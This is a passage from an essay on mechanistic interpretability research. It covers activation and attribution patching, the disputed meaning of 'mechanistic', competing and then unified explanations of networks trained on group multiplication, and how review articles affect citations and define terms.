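In each row, one experiment suggests that A matters and the other suggests that it does not. Statisticians who study mediation call this sort of dependence an interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses mediation analysis to derive what activation patching measures, and finds that the standard quantity mixes the effect that passes through a component with interaction effects. Practitioners knew informally that something like this could go wrong, but a beginner who traced the method only to 2022 had no reason to look for a formal treatment in the statistics literature.

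The 2023 post also contained a new method, attribution patching, which began as a project at Anthropic. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every value tested. Nanda proposed estimating the effect of each patch from the slope of the output:

estimated effect = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) · *g*

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the activation's values on the first and second prompts, and *g* is the rate at which the output score changes with that activation on the second. Three passes through the model give an estimate for every activation at once. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. The three passes take about as long as four runs, because the one that computes *g* takes roughly twice as long as an ordinary run. The approximation works well for small parts such as single heads but poorly for the whole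 residual stream. Other researchers later refined it, which makes it the best example of a lasting research contribution from this teaching material, although the post was only partly an explainer.

### Drawing the boundary

Saphra and Wiegreffe complain more broadly that the guides cut the field off from its past. They write that popular tutorials often begin their reading on language models with work from 2021 or 2022, which leaves newcomers with little idea of what came before. They also criticise Nanda for avoiding a strict technical definition of the field and saying instead that it "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste.

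The glossary is somewhat better than this suggests. Near the top, Nanda defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a network from its weights into algorithms people can understand. The remark about culture comes later, where he tries to distinguish the field from the rest of interpretability. He warns there that he is biased and calls the passage an attempt to "articulate these vibes". He also links to reviews of older work, including one on probing.

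But he put probing under the heading "Non-MI Techniques", with a warning that these were outside his main expertise, so a beginner could reasonably have skipped it. The ROME paper's editing method is on the same list, while the paper's patching method is among the core techniques. Saphra and Wiegreffe find this incoherent. The split makes sense if the field is about understanding models rather than changing them, but he never states that rule in the glossary.

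Readers noticed the problem at the time. A commenter on Nanda's first reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, asked why a survey of methods for studying networks' internals belonged to "the rest of interpretability". Nanda conceded the point and admitted to having only "vaguely skimmed" the survey. This is forgivable in a personal reading list, but it becomes a problem when many newcomers rely on one person's list, because the field tends to lose track of work that person has not read.

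### Four meanings of one word

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which researchers use "mechanistic":

| Meaning | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Induction heads, which explain how a model continues "ABABA" with "B" |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | A probe that detects a concept in the activations, with no test of whether the model uses it |
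| Narrow cultural | Research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community | A paper by people who came to the subject through AI safety, whatever their method |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research | Work by long-standing language-processing researchers who have adopted the label |

The gender-bias study shows why the distinction is useful. It meets both technical definitions, since Vig and colleagues intervened on a model's internals to find causes, but not the narrow cultural one, because the mechanistic community was still studying images in 2020. Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition, under which an explanation must cover the whole path from input to output. The explanation based on induction heads would then fail too, because it doesn't cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

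Olah coined the term, and he and his colleagues first used it publicly in the Circuits thread in Distill in 2020. At the time, most interpretability research on images used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's answer, and critics had begun to doubt that these were reliable. Olah wanted a name for the project of working out what the neurons and weights do, which for image networks was a really different kind of work from making saliency maps.

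The label "mechanistic" made less sense once the Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Language-processing researchers had been analysing the internals of such models since about 2016, studying attention heads and individual neurons and using probes. They had run a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and their field's main conference had an interpretability track by 2020. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, the newcomers' methods and goals directly continued this work, but their culture set them apart. The original contrast with saliency also faded, because attribution patching uses the same kind of slope calculation as many saliency maps.

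### Complaints of reinvention

For a while the two communities had little contact and knew little about each other. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would help others build dangerous AI. Many language-processing researchers did not know the mechanistic community existed.

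When mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences, people who had worked on language models for longer accused them of presenting old methods as new. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that a paper on controlling models' representations had ignored about five years of research. Jacob Andreas, another language-processing researcher, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe quote several similar remarks. Nearly all come from social media, so they are good evidence that people were annoyed but do not show how much work researchers duplicated.

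The history of random baselines suggests that the harm went beyond hurt feelings. In 2018 and 2019, language-processing researchers found that some probing methods appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and they designed better controls in response. Sparse autoencoders became popular several years later, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which compared them with nearly random versions, did not appear until 2026. Researchers who knew the probing literature might have run that check sooner. Saphra and Wiegreffe had warned in 2024 that many of the old criticisms of probes also applied to autoencoders.

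They also credit the newcomers, the mechanistic community, with making the subject popular, and praise the interest, energy and opportunities this brought. Charities had given millions in grants, and students applying for PhDs were especially keen on the topic. This explains why established researchers took up the label: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The guides deserve part of the credit for the subject's new popularity, as do the funders, the training programmes and the general excitement about language models.

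A popular guide that covered the field's history poorly was better than no guide at all, because a bad reading list is easier to fix than a lack of readers. But Nanda could have added a few paragraphs on the work of 2016 to 2020 with little effort if someone who knew that work had helped.

### "Mechanistic?" as distillation

"Mechanistic?" is itself distillation by Olah and Carter's standards. Saphra and Wiegreffe reported no experiments. They separated the meanings of a confusing word and explained how the confusion arose, which reduces the research debt caused by bad terminology. Both had worked in language-processing interpretability, so they were not neutral, but they discussed the paper with Nanda, Olah and Belinkov.

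Later authors seem to have taken up the history more readily than the four definitions. Lan and colleagues cite the paper for the point that open online communities drove many advances, which is true but not its main argument. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, retell the clash between the communities at some length and conclude that it led to a productive dialogue. They then propose their own definition, the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into "human-understandable algorithms".

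Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also change the story in retelling it. They cite Saphra and Wiegreffe as saying that the two communities were "united by the same goal: AI safety", but Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that both groups wanted to understand and improve their tools, and that concern about catastrophic risk was characteristic of the mechanistic side. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka add that academics have not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic", whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe titled a section "We are all mechanistic now". Searching Web of Science, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 23 publications from 2024 that matched both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning", against 960 for "interpretable machine learning". As they acknowledge, such searches miss blog posts and any paper that doesn't use the label, so the figures can't settle how widely academics have adopted the word.

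### One field or two in 2026

The methods have largely merged. Nanda filed probing under "Non-MI Techniques" in 2022, but in 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called "really simple, really boring" and effective. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) restated activation patching, mediation analysis, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other methods in a single mathematical language of cause and effect. Geiger was one of the first to patch activations, in 2020, and the 2025 paper lists "mechanistic interpretability" among its keywords.

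Researchers from both sides also work together more. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had 29 authors, including Nanda and others from AI safety alongside academics such as Geiger, Bau and Mor Geva. In his updated advice to beginners, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Nanda recommends Belinkov's and Wiegreffe's labs as good places to do interpretability research.

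In the same guide, Nanda now counts as mechanistic any approach to understanding a model that uses its internals, which is close to Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad technical meaning. He no longer thinks full reverse engineering is the right goal. When a reader asked whether "mechanistic" used to require a causal explanation, someone, apparently Nanda, replied that the definition had "somewhat drifted over time" and that using internals and being rigorous were separate questions. This position is sensible, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definition still requires an algorithm as the end result. Under theirs, a probe that reliably detects deception without explaining how it arises would hardly count.

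The academic and non-academic halves of the community are still somewhat separate. Nanda tells beginners that the two are often best followed in different places, and that people in the field care less about peer review than most academics do. New introductions can still start partway through the field's history. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability*, an interactive guide by a neuroscientist for experts in other fields, begins its account of transformers with the 2021 "Mathematical Framework".

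Guides also go out of date. The 2022 list of open problems included a section on small models trained on algorithmic tasks, a topic on which Nanda had done well-known work. In 2025 he advised beginners against working on this topic and warned that people who catch up by reading older material often choose projects the field has moved past. An outdated list of problems can do more harm than an outdated glossary, because a beginner may spend months on one of the problems.

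Nanda's 2025 advice relies much less on a single reference text. He suggests spending at most a month on the basics, with a language model as tutor, and provides files of papers and documentation to paste into it. The tutor still depends on good explanations written by somebody, but the student may never learn who wrote them, so it is even harder for explainers to get credit through citations.

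## Two explanations of group multiplication and the paper that joined them

Nanda also helped write one of two papers that explained the same small neural network in incompatible ways. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted both, one in 2023 and the other in 2024. A third paper then showed that each had described part of what the network does. Readers of the first two papers had to work out for themselves whether the explanations were really rivals and, if so, which to believe, a research debt that had little to do with bad writing.

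### The task

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to give an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves any element it is combined with unchanged. Every element has an inverse, and combining the two gives the identity. The way a longer calculation is bracketed must not affect its result. Mathematicians often call the rule multiplication even when it is something else. On a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, the rule is addition that starts again at 0 after 4, so 2 + 4 = 1. The shuffles of a pack of cards also form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Three cards have six possible shuffles, including the one that leaves every card where it is.

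The main experiments used S₅, the group of all 120 shuffles of five objects, which has 120 × 120 = 14,400 products to learn. The network receives two shuffles as arbitrary labels that don't describe what the shuffles do. It looks up a list of numbers for each, combines them in a single layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and scores each of the 120 possible answers. These networks first memorise the products they train on and only much later start getting unseen ones right, a delay known as grokking. By then they must have learned something about the group's structure, and the two explanations differ on what that is.

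### Group elements as matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network uses representations in the mathematical sense. A representation assigns a matrix to every group element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their product. On the five-hour clock, hour *k* can be represented by a rotation by *k* fifths of a turn. Rotating by two fifths and then four fifths gives six fifths, the same rotation as one fifth.

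Their proposed algorithm looks up the matrices for the two inputs and multiplies them. For each candidate answer *c*, it then multiplies the result by the inverse of *c*'s matrix and takes the trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The trace of a rotation is twice the cosine of its angle, so apart from the factor of two, the scores for 2 + 4 are cos(2π(2 + 4 − *c*)/5):

| Candidate *c* | Rotation left over | Score |
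|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 of a turn | 0.31 |
| 1 | None | 1 |
| 2 | 4/5 of a turn | 0.31 |
| 3 | 3/5 of a turn | −0.81 |
| 4 | 2/5 of a turn | −0.81 |

The right answer cancels the rotation exactly, leaving the identity matrix, and no matrix in a representation has a larger trace. The same procedure works for other groups. Nanda and others had already found a network that used sines and cosines to add on a 113-hour clock. The paper by Chughtai and colleagues was also a unification, because it showed that this seemingly ad hoc method was one case of a general one.

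For S₅, they found that the traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in a network's scores. One is the sign representation, which records only whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other is the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. When they deleted the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard matrix of the product, the network did worse than random guessing.

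The explanation was weakest at the multiplication step, because ReLU neurons have no obvious way to multiply matrices. Chughtai and colleagues could extract the product's matrix from the hidden layer almost perfectly, but it accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the neurons that supposedly computed it. They worked out how ReLU neurons could multiply only for one-dimensional representations, where each matrix is a single number.

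### Sorting shuffles into blocks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, and multiplying all its elements by one element of the larger group gives a coset of the same size. With three cards, the two shuffles that leave the top card on top form a subgroup. Its cosets divide the six shuffles into three pairs according to where the top card goes.

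Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two shuffles in a row send the top card to the bottom. It can do so by adding two numbers:

| Position | Number added if the first shuffle moves the top card here | Number added if the second shuffle moves the card here to the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −2 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −2 | 2 |

The total is zero exactly when the two positions match, which is when the top card ends up at the bottom. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron for five cards that works the same way, with the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

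ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so one neuron misses some of the mismatches, and a second neuron with the signs reversed detects them. If either neuron is active, the top card has not gone to the bottom, so the output layer raises the scores of all the shuffles that put it somewhere else. Covering every combination of card and position takes nine of these detectors for three cards and 25 for five, and together the detectors leave only one possible answer.

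Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ for the one whose cosets best matched each neuron. They did the same for the 1,455 subgroups of S₆, the group of six-card shuffles. In 228 trained networks, more than 99% of neurons passed their test for varying less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within a coset. Removing the neurons that failed the test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S₅. Apart from the sign representation, they found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplied matrices. This contradicted a paper that Nanda had supervised, and they thank him for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

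### Tests that both explanations pass

The two studies were hard to compare because most of the evidence fitted both explanations. Lan and colleagues, who use the case to argue for continuous reviewing, call the studies incomparable because of their experimental methods, which is misleading because both used the same task and architecture.

A three-card example shows why the network's scores could not settle the matter. The six shuffles have a representation as the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. Each candidate answer can be compared with the right one in two ways, by counting the cards that end up in the same position or by taking the trace that Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm would use:

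| Candidate answer | How many | Cards in the right position | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Two cards swapped | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All three cards misplaced | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The trace is always one less than the number of cards in the right position, and this also holds for the standard representation for five cards. A network that only counted matching positions would therefore produce scores that looked like traces without multiplying a matrix. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this relationship.

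They also tried to test their explanation by deliberately altering the networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, repeated these tests on a clock with 53 hours. Cosets are all the same size and 53 is prime, so the only possible blocks are single hours or the whole clock, and the coset explanation cannot apply. The effects were in the same direction anyway:

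| Alteration | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on the 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the number lists for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Stander and colleagues found it particularly strange that the last alteration made the networks more confident in the right answers, which they thought the representation account did not predict. Wu and colleagues found a simple reason. ReLU(*x*) equals half of *x* plus half of |*x*|, and the plain *x* terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Using |*x*| instead of ReLU roughly doubles what is left, so a network that is nearly always right becomes more confident. The alterations could have shown that an explanation was wrong, but passing them was only weak evidence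 for the coset explanation.

### The triangle behind the numbers

Wu and colleagues found both properties in every network they examined. A neuron's weights came from a single representation and were nearly constant on cosets. Neither paper had explained how the neurons worked together. Many sets of numbers would cancel as the coset account requires, including some so close together that the network's output would hardly differ between a match and a mismatch. The coset account also left out the bias, a fixed adjustment to each answer's score.

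The three-card case shows how the two accounts are connected, because the matrices and the cosets describe the same equilateral triangle. Its corners represent the top, middle and bottom positions. Each shuffle rotates or reflects the triangle, which gives the matrices of the representation. The numbers in the coset detector, 2, 0 and −2, are the positions of the corners measured along a line through the centre, with a suitable direction and scale.

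In general, the network needs a finite set of points that the representation's matrices only move onto one another. Wu and colleagues call this a ρ-set, after ρ, the usual symbol for a representation. The standard representation of S₅ has one with five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The network has a neuron, or several that act as one, for every pair of points *b* and *b*′. If *x* and *y* are the inputs (with *y* the shuffle that happens first) and *a* is the direction of the line, the score for candidate *z* is, up to scale,

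−Σ *b*ᵀρ(*z*)*b*′ · ReLU[*b*ᵀρ(*x*)*a* − *a*ᵀρ(*y*)*b*′]

The bracket measures how far apart two points are along the line, and it is zero if the true product moves *b*′ to *b*. Otherwise the neuron may be active, and if so, it counts against candidates that do move *b*′ to *b*. The network thus gets the effect of matrix multiplication by adding up many comparisons.

The unified account predicts that the right answer will win by the same margin for every pair of inputs if all the neurons for a representation use the same line. With corners one unit from the centre and distances of 2, 0 and −2, the formula gives 4 to the right answer, 1 to two of the wrong answers and −2 to the other three. All 36 pairs of three-card shuffles produce the same six scores, but which answer gets which score depends on the pair. The scores resemble the traces but do not match them exactly, which may partly explain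 why traces did not account for all the variation in the S₅ scores.

It also solves a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues left open. S₅ has another representation with 4 × 4 matrices, which reverses the signs of the matrices for odd shuffles. They expected networks to learn it as often as the standard one, but networks learned the standard one clearly more often. According to Wu and colleagues, the sign-reversed representation's smallest ρ-set has ten points instead of five, so a complete set of pairs takes 100 neurons instead of 25. The six-dimensional representation would need 400, and it never appeared in 50 training runs of a 128-neuron network. The rule isn't strict, because a five-dimensional representation that should need 144 neurons did sometimes appear, presumably with some pairs missing.

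### Checking an explanation by proof

Wu and colleagues then tested whether their explanation was complete enough to prove how accurate a network is. They wrote a program, called a verifier, that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a minimum accuracy. A false explanation must never make this minimum too high, though it can make it uselessly low. The verifier works in four steps:

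1. Build an idealised copy of the network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the right answer wins in the copy. Since the margin is the same for every pair of inputs, one pair is enough.
3. For each pair, calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the copy's.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must get all of these right.

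They trained 100 networks on S₅. Running each network on all 14,400 pairs took 2.01 seconds on average and gave a mean accuracy of 100%. The verifier took 0.61 seconds and proved a mean accuracy of 51%, but few networks were near that average. It proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and nothing useful for about half.

When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that 38 of the networks did not fit the explanation. In some, different neurons used different lines, and these networks tended to perform slightly worse and have larger weights. In others, some pairs of points were missing. The remaining 62 networks included all 45 successes. The share that did not fit was higher for two other groups, at 48% for the shuffles of four cards and 78% for the even shuffles of five. Without the proofs, the researchers might well have claimed to understand all of these networks, because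 every one they examined had both properties reported earlier.

A verifier based only on cosets gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. It had to assume the worst about everything the coset account doesn't specify, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic. A low guarantee is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, although a high one is strong evidence for it. The time saving doesn't include the work of finding the explanation, for which they ran an automated search several times per network and kept the version that gave the best guarantee.

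### Explanation or discovery

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. It had four authors, one of whom had a partial grant, and used a single graphics card for training, so it was cheap compared with Anthropic's papers. Conference publication is the most conventional kind of research credit, but it is harder to say what this paper received it for.

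One part of the work was pure distillation. Wu and colleagues proved that a set of neuron weights comes from a single representation and is constant on cosets if and only if it has their ρ-set form. Anyone with the two earlier papers and enough algebra could have proved this without training a network. The proof shows that the two properties are compatible, but it doesn't explain how the neurons combine. To work that out, the team had to fit matrices to the trained weights, notice that the matrices had an unusually simple form and find that they clustered into a few points.

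The abstract puts "previously unidentified structure" ahead of the unification, and most of the numbers it reports concern the proofs. Reviewers probably cared about both, but a paper with only the algebra would have been much harder to publish. The case is weak evidence that institutions reward explanation alone, but better evidence for Olah and Carter's claim that explaining can transform an idea, because the attempt to reconcile two papers led to a discovery that neither contained. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* similarly argues that the "Clock" and "Pizza" accounts of modular addition describe a single mechanism, and supports this with new measurements of the networks' geometry.

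The reconciliation has not reached everyone. The undated forum post *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, a newcomer's first interpretability project, still treats representations and cosets as competing hypotheses. Its author trained networks on two groups of 104 elements and found that cosets added nothing to what the representations already explained, which fits the unified account. But the tests covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets coincide, so they don't address cases like the three-card detector above, which relies on a subgroup that is not normal. The author also measured how much of the scores the full matrices explained beyond their traces. Contrary to the author's prediction, this share was larger for the group whose representations need only real numbers, and the author could not explain why. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues gave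 preliminary results on representations that need complex numbers.

### From 120 shuffles to a language model

Stander and colleagues list advantages that researchers studying real models lack: they could test every possible input, the network was small, and mathematicians had studied the task thoroughly. Even so, two careful teams disagreed. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and most prompts have no single right continuation to measure accuracy against.

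In principle, proofs should help most when nobody can test every input, but they require an explanation that accounts for nearly everything in the network. A verifier must assume the worst possible effect from whatever the explanation leaves out, and even in a 128-neuron network this often left no useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues also failed to get a meaningful bound on the networks' loss, which is the usual measure for language models and reflects confidence as well as accuracy.

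Researchers may not agree on when two explanations are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* argues that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. It proposes treating two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and it includes an algorithm for estimating whether two models share an interpretation without first describing it. Such a test might have suggested sooner that the representation and coset accounts belonged together, though it could not have supplied the triangle.

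The check using the 53-hour clock is much easier to copy. Before treating a successful intervention as support for an explanation, a researcher can repeat it on a model for which the explanation must be false. This requires a second model and a willingness to find that the intervention succeeds there too, but no group theory or proof.

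## Review articles and what they do to the work they cite

Wu and colleagues reconciled only two papers. A review article, also called a survey, organises and assesses dozens or hundreds, and journals have long published reviews alongside new results. This kind of distillation already earns ordinary academic credit, so it should be an easy case for Olah and Carter. But some of a review's citations would otherwise have gone to the papers it covers.

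### Promote or poach

The best general evidence comes from outside machine learning. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) analysed 5.9 million articles from 1,155 journals, published between 1990 and 2016, to test whether reviews promote the papers they cite or take citations away from them. They counted anything in an Annual Reviews journal as a review. Annual Reviews publishes about fifty journals, whose editors invite established experts to summarise a field. These reviews cited about 509,000 of the 5.9 million articles, or roughly 9%.

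A typical paper's citations peak around its fifth year and then decline whether or not a review cites it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. McMahan and McFarland therefore built a statistical model that predicts a paper's citations in each year from its age, length, subject, journal and several other characteristics. The model estimates how far citations depart from that prediction once an Annual Review has cited the paper, excluding citations from the reviews themselves. It also adjusts for how likely a reviewer was to pick the paper, based on how often other authors cited it together with papers that reviewers did pick.

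In McMahan and McFarland's model, the average article in the whole sample gets about 11% fewer citations in every year after a review first cites it. Among papers that reviewers actually cited, the median predicted loss is 38% (a factor of 0.617). The figures differ because they describe different papers. Most articles in the sample never appeared in an Annual Review, so they provide no information about what a review would do to them, and McMahan and McFarland explain in a note that they may pull the 11% estimate towards zero. The 38% covers only reviewed papers and takes each paper's own characteristics into account. A simpler version of the model, in which the effect varies between journals but not between papers, gives an average loss of about 33%.

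For a paper that would otherwise receive 20 citations in a given year, the estimates work out as follows:

| Estimate | Factor | Citations after one review | Citations after three reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average paper | 0.888 | 17.8 | 15.8 |
| Average paper, simpler model | 0.670 | 13.4 | 9.0 |
| Median reviewed paper | 0.617 | 12.3 | 7.6 |

The last column follows from the model's logarithmic scale for counting reviews, on which the second and third reviews together have the same proportional effect as the first. McMahan and McFarland put the average loss after a third review at about 30%, but the scale they describe gives 21%. The bottom row is probably more relevant than the top one to someone whose paper has just appeared in an Annual Review.

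Descriptions of the 38% figure vary slightly. Social Science Space's *does research being in a review article cannibalize your citations* (2021), a plain-language summary of the study, correctly describes it as the loss for the median paper. Times Higher Education's *Literature reviews ‘poach attention’ from original research* describes it as the loss "on average".

### Where the attention goes

About 30% of reviewed papers should gain citations, and about 12% of those, or under 4% of all reviewed papers, should more than double their citations. To find out which papers benefit, McMahan and McFarland drew a network of each review's references, linking two papers whenever a later author cited both. They compared the network in the seven years before the review with the seven years after.

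Before a review is published, the literature typically consists of several tight clusters with a few links between them. Afterwards the clusters loosen, and more of the links run through a handful of central papers. Well-connected papers that already linked the clusters are the most likely to become central. For example, a 1996 review of insect populations brought together separate groups of researchers. Papers on insect evolution and geography then began to cite new genetic work, while a once closely linked group of papers on interactions between species broke up.

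Young fields often develop this way on their own. To account for this, McMahan and McFarland matched about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with similar articles published elsewhere, many of them also reviews. The matching cut the estimated loosening of the clusters from 0.21 standard deviations to 0.07, so much of it would probably have happened anyway. Bridging papers also gain little centrality, only slightly more than 0.1 standard deviations even for those near the top in both centrality and bridging. The citation losses are much larger than these changes in the network.

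An older study, *The kiss of death?* (Lachance, Poirier and Larivière, 2014), found no significant change in citations to biomedical papers from 1990 after review articles first cited them in 1992 or 1995. Its sample covers one field and one year of publication, so it is much narrower than McMahan and McFarland's. Both results could be right if only authoritative reviews divert citations. McMahan and McFarland do think Annual Reviews have a special authority, although they cannot tell whether it comes from the journals' name or from the eminent people who write for them.

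It is risky to apply these figures to interpretability, where people mostly write reviews without an invitation from a publisher like Annual Reviews. The data also come from an index that covers journals but not conference proceedings, and they include no machine-learning preprints. Reviewed papers lost more citations when most of their own references were to indexed journals. Interpretability papers rely heavily on conference papers, preprints and blog posts, so they may lose fewer citations when reviewed.

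### A young field with many reviews

Bereska and Gavves presented *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) as a way to address "research debt", citing Olah and Carter. They published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, and described it as the first comprehensive exploration of the field, while acknowledging two shorter technical reviews from about the same time. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed nine recent reviews of mechanistic interpretability and related topics.

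Sharkey and colleagues aimed instead to say what researchers should work on next. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, assembled their views on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, and the paper includes a warning that individual authors may not agree with all of it. Reviews have grown since then. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, catalogue more than 200 papers and promise to keep the list up to date. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, from November 2026, has 27 authors and more than 180 pages, including nearly 50 of references.

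Having this many reviews creates a new form of noise, because a newcomer must choose among them. The choice matters because the reviews disagree about basic terms.

### What is a feature?

| Review | Feature | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Bereska and Gavves, 2024 | A unit of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors | Features and the weights that connect them |
| Sharkey and colleagues, 2025 | No formal definition | A group of components, which researchers find by following a set procedure |
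| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025 | An interpretable property encoded in neurons; formally, a direction in activation space | The smallest part of the network that performs a given task, with neurons as its nodes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | As an object of study, a direction that a sparse autoencoder has learned | Something to find when locating the source of a behaviour |
| *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026 | A geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and affects how the model expresses it | Components or features, and the information flowing between them |

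Researchers using these four definitions could agree on every measurement of a model and still count different numbers of features in it. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Bereska and Gavves count the circle as a feature. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's formal definition excludes it because a circle is not a direction. Zhang and colleagues would count several features, one for each direction that an autoencoder used to approximate the circle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* would count one feature, provided that changing the circle changes the model's output about days.

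Induction heads pose a similar problem for the definitions of a circuit. They work through two attention heads, and a head is neither a neuron nor, in the usual sense, a feature. Read literally, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definition and Bereska and Gavves's both exclude the best-known circuit in language models. Nobody applies the definitions that strictly, and Bereska and Gavves list induction circuits among their examples of recurring patterns. The 2026 definition avoids the problem by allowing whole components as nodes.

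The reviewers also disagree about whether a feature must be understandable to humans. Bereska and Gavves argue that it need not be, since a model may represent things for which humans have no concept, while Kowalska and Kwaśnicka make interpretability part of the definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* is unclear on this point. It formally defines features in terms of concepts and allows that concepts may have no natural human description, but just before that definition it restricts features to concepts that humans can interpret.

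Bereska and Gavves are also inconsistent. They define a feature as something that cannot be broken down further, then present the idea that features are directions as a hypothesis, with the circle as evidence against its strict form. But a page later they begin discussing circuits with the words "Having defined features as directions in activation space", so a reader who started there would mistake the hypothesis for the definition.

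Sharkey and colleagues handle the ambiguity of "feature" best, at least for careful readers. They write that satisfying definitions are elusive and use "latent" for what a sparse autoencoder learns, which distinguishes it from what the network represents. Zhang and colleagues use "feature" for both. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis", which seems right. A reviewer can report such a disagreement or pick a side, but cannot settle it by defining the term.

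### Where does a probe belong?

The reviews divide up the field in equally different ways. Bereska and Gavves describe four paradigms, working from the outside of a model inwards:

- Behavioural research compares inputs with outputs.
- Attributional research measures how much each part of the input influenced the output.
- Concept-based research looks inside the model for signs of high-level concepts.
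- Mechanistic research works out the computation from its parts.

In this scheme, probes are concept-based tools, but Bereska and Gavves cover them in their chapter on mechanistic methods and admit that there is no clear-cut line between the two categories.

Sharkey and colleagues treat concept-based work as one of two approaches within mechanistic interpretability. In the other, which they call reverse engineering, researchers split a network into parts and ask what each part does. In concept-based work, they start with a concept and look for the parts that represent it, for example with probes. This division is more useful for planning experiments, because the two approaches fail in different ways. Reverse engineering can start from the wrong parts, and a probe can find information that the model never uses.

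Zhang and colleagues sort methods by purpose into those that locate the source of a behaviour and those that steer the model. They put probing in the first group. *Understanding AI from the Inside* counts research as mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and tests causes by intervening. Probing alone does not meet this definition, but it becomes part of a mechanistic study once the researcher changes the activations along the direction the probe found and checks the effect.

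Each scheme suits its authors' purpose, and a field can use several. But new reviewers have a reason to make earlier schemes look worse than they are. Zhang and colleagues justify their survey partly by saying that earlier ones treated the field as an observational science and often blurred the difference between diagnosis and intervention. Yet Bereska and Gavves had separate sections on observation and intervention, and a table that labelled each method as one or the other. Zhang and colleagues could have claimed a smaller advance, since the interventions they cover are meant to improve a model, whereas those in the earlier review mostly test explanations.

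### What the reviewers remember

Reviews can restore older work to a field's history or leave it out. Nanda's glossary traced activation patching to 2022, but Bereska and Gavves list the 2020 study of gender bias alongside the later work. They also connect sparse autoencoders to research on sparse coding from the 1990s. For most of the older research on networks' internals, they refer readers to an earlier survey. Sharkey and colleagues go back further on some topics, including early theories of how networks spread information across neurons. But their short history of mechanistic work begins with image networks and leaves out the language researchers who were using probes in the same years.

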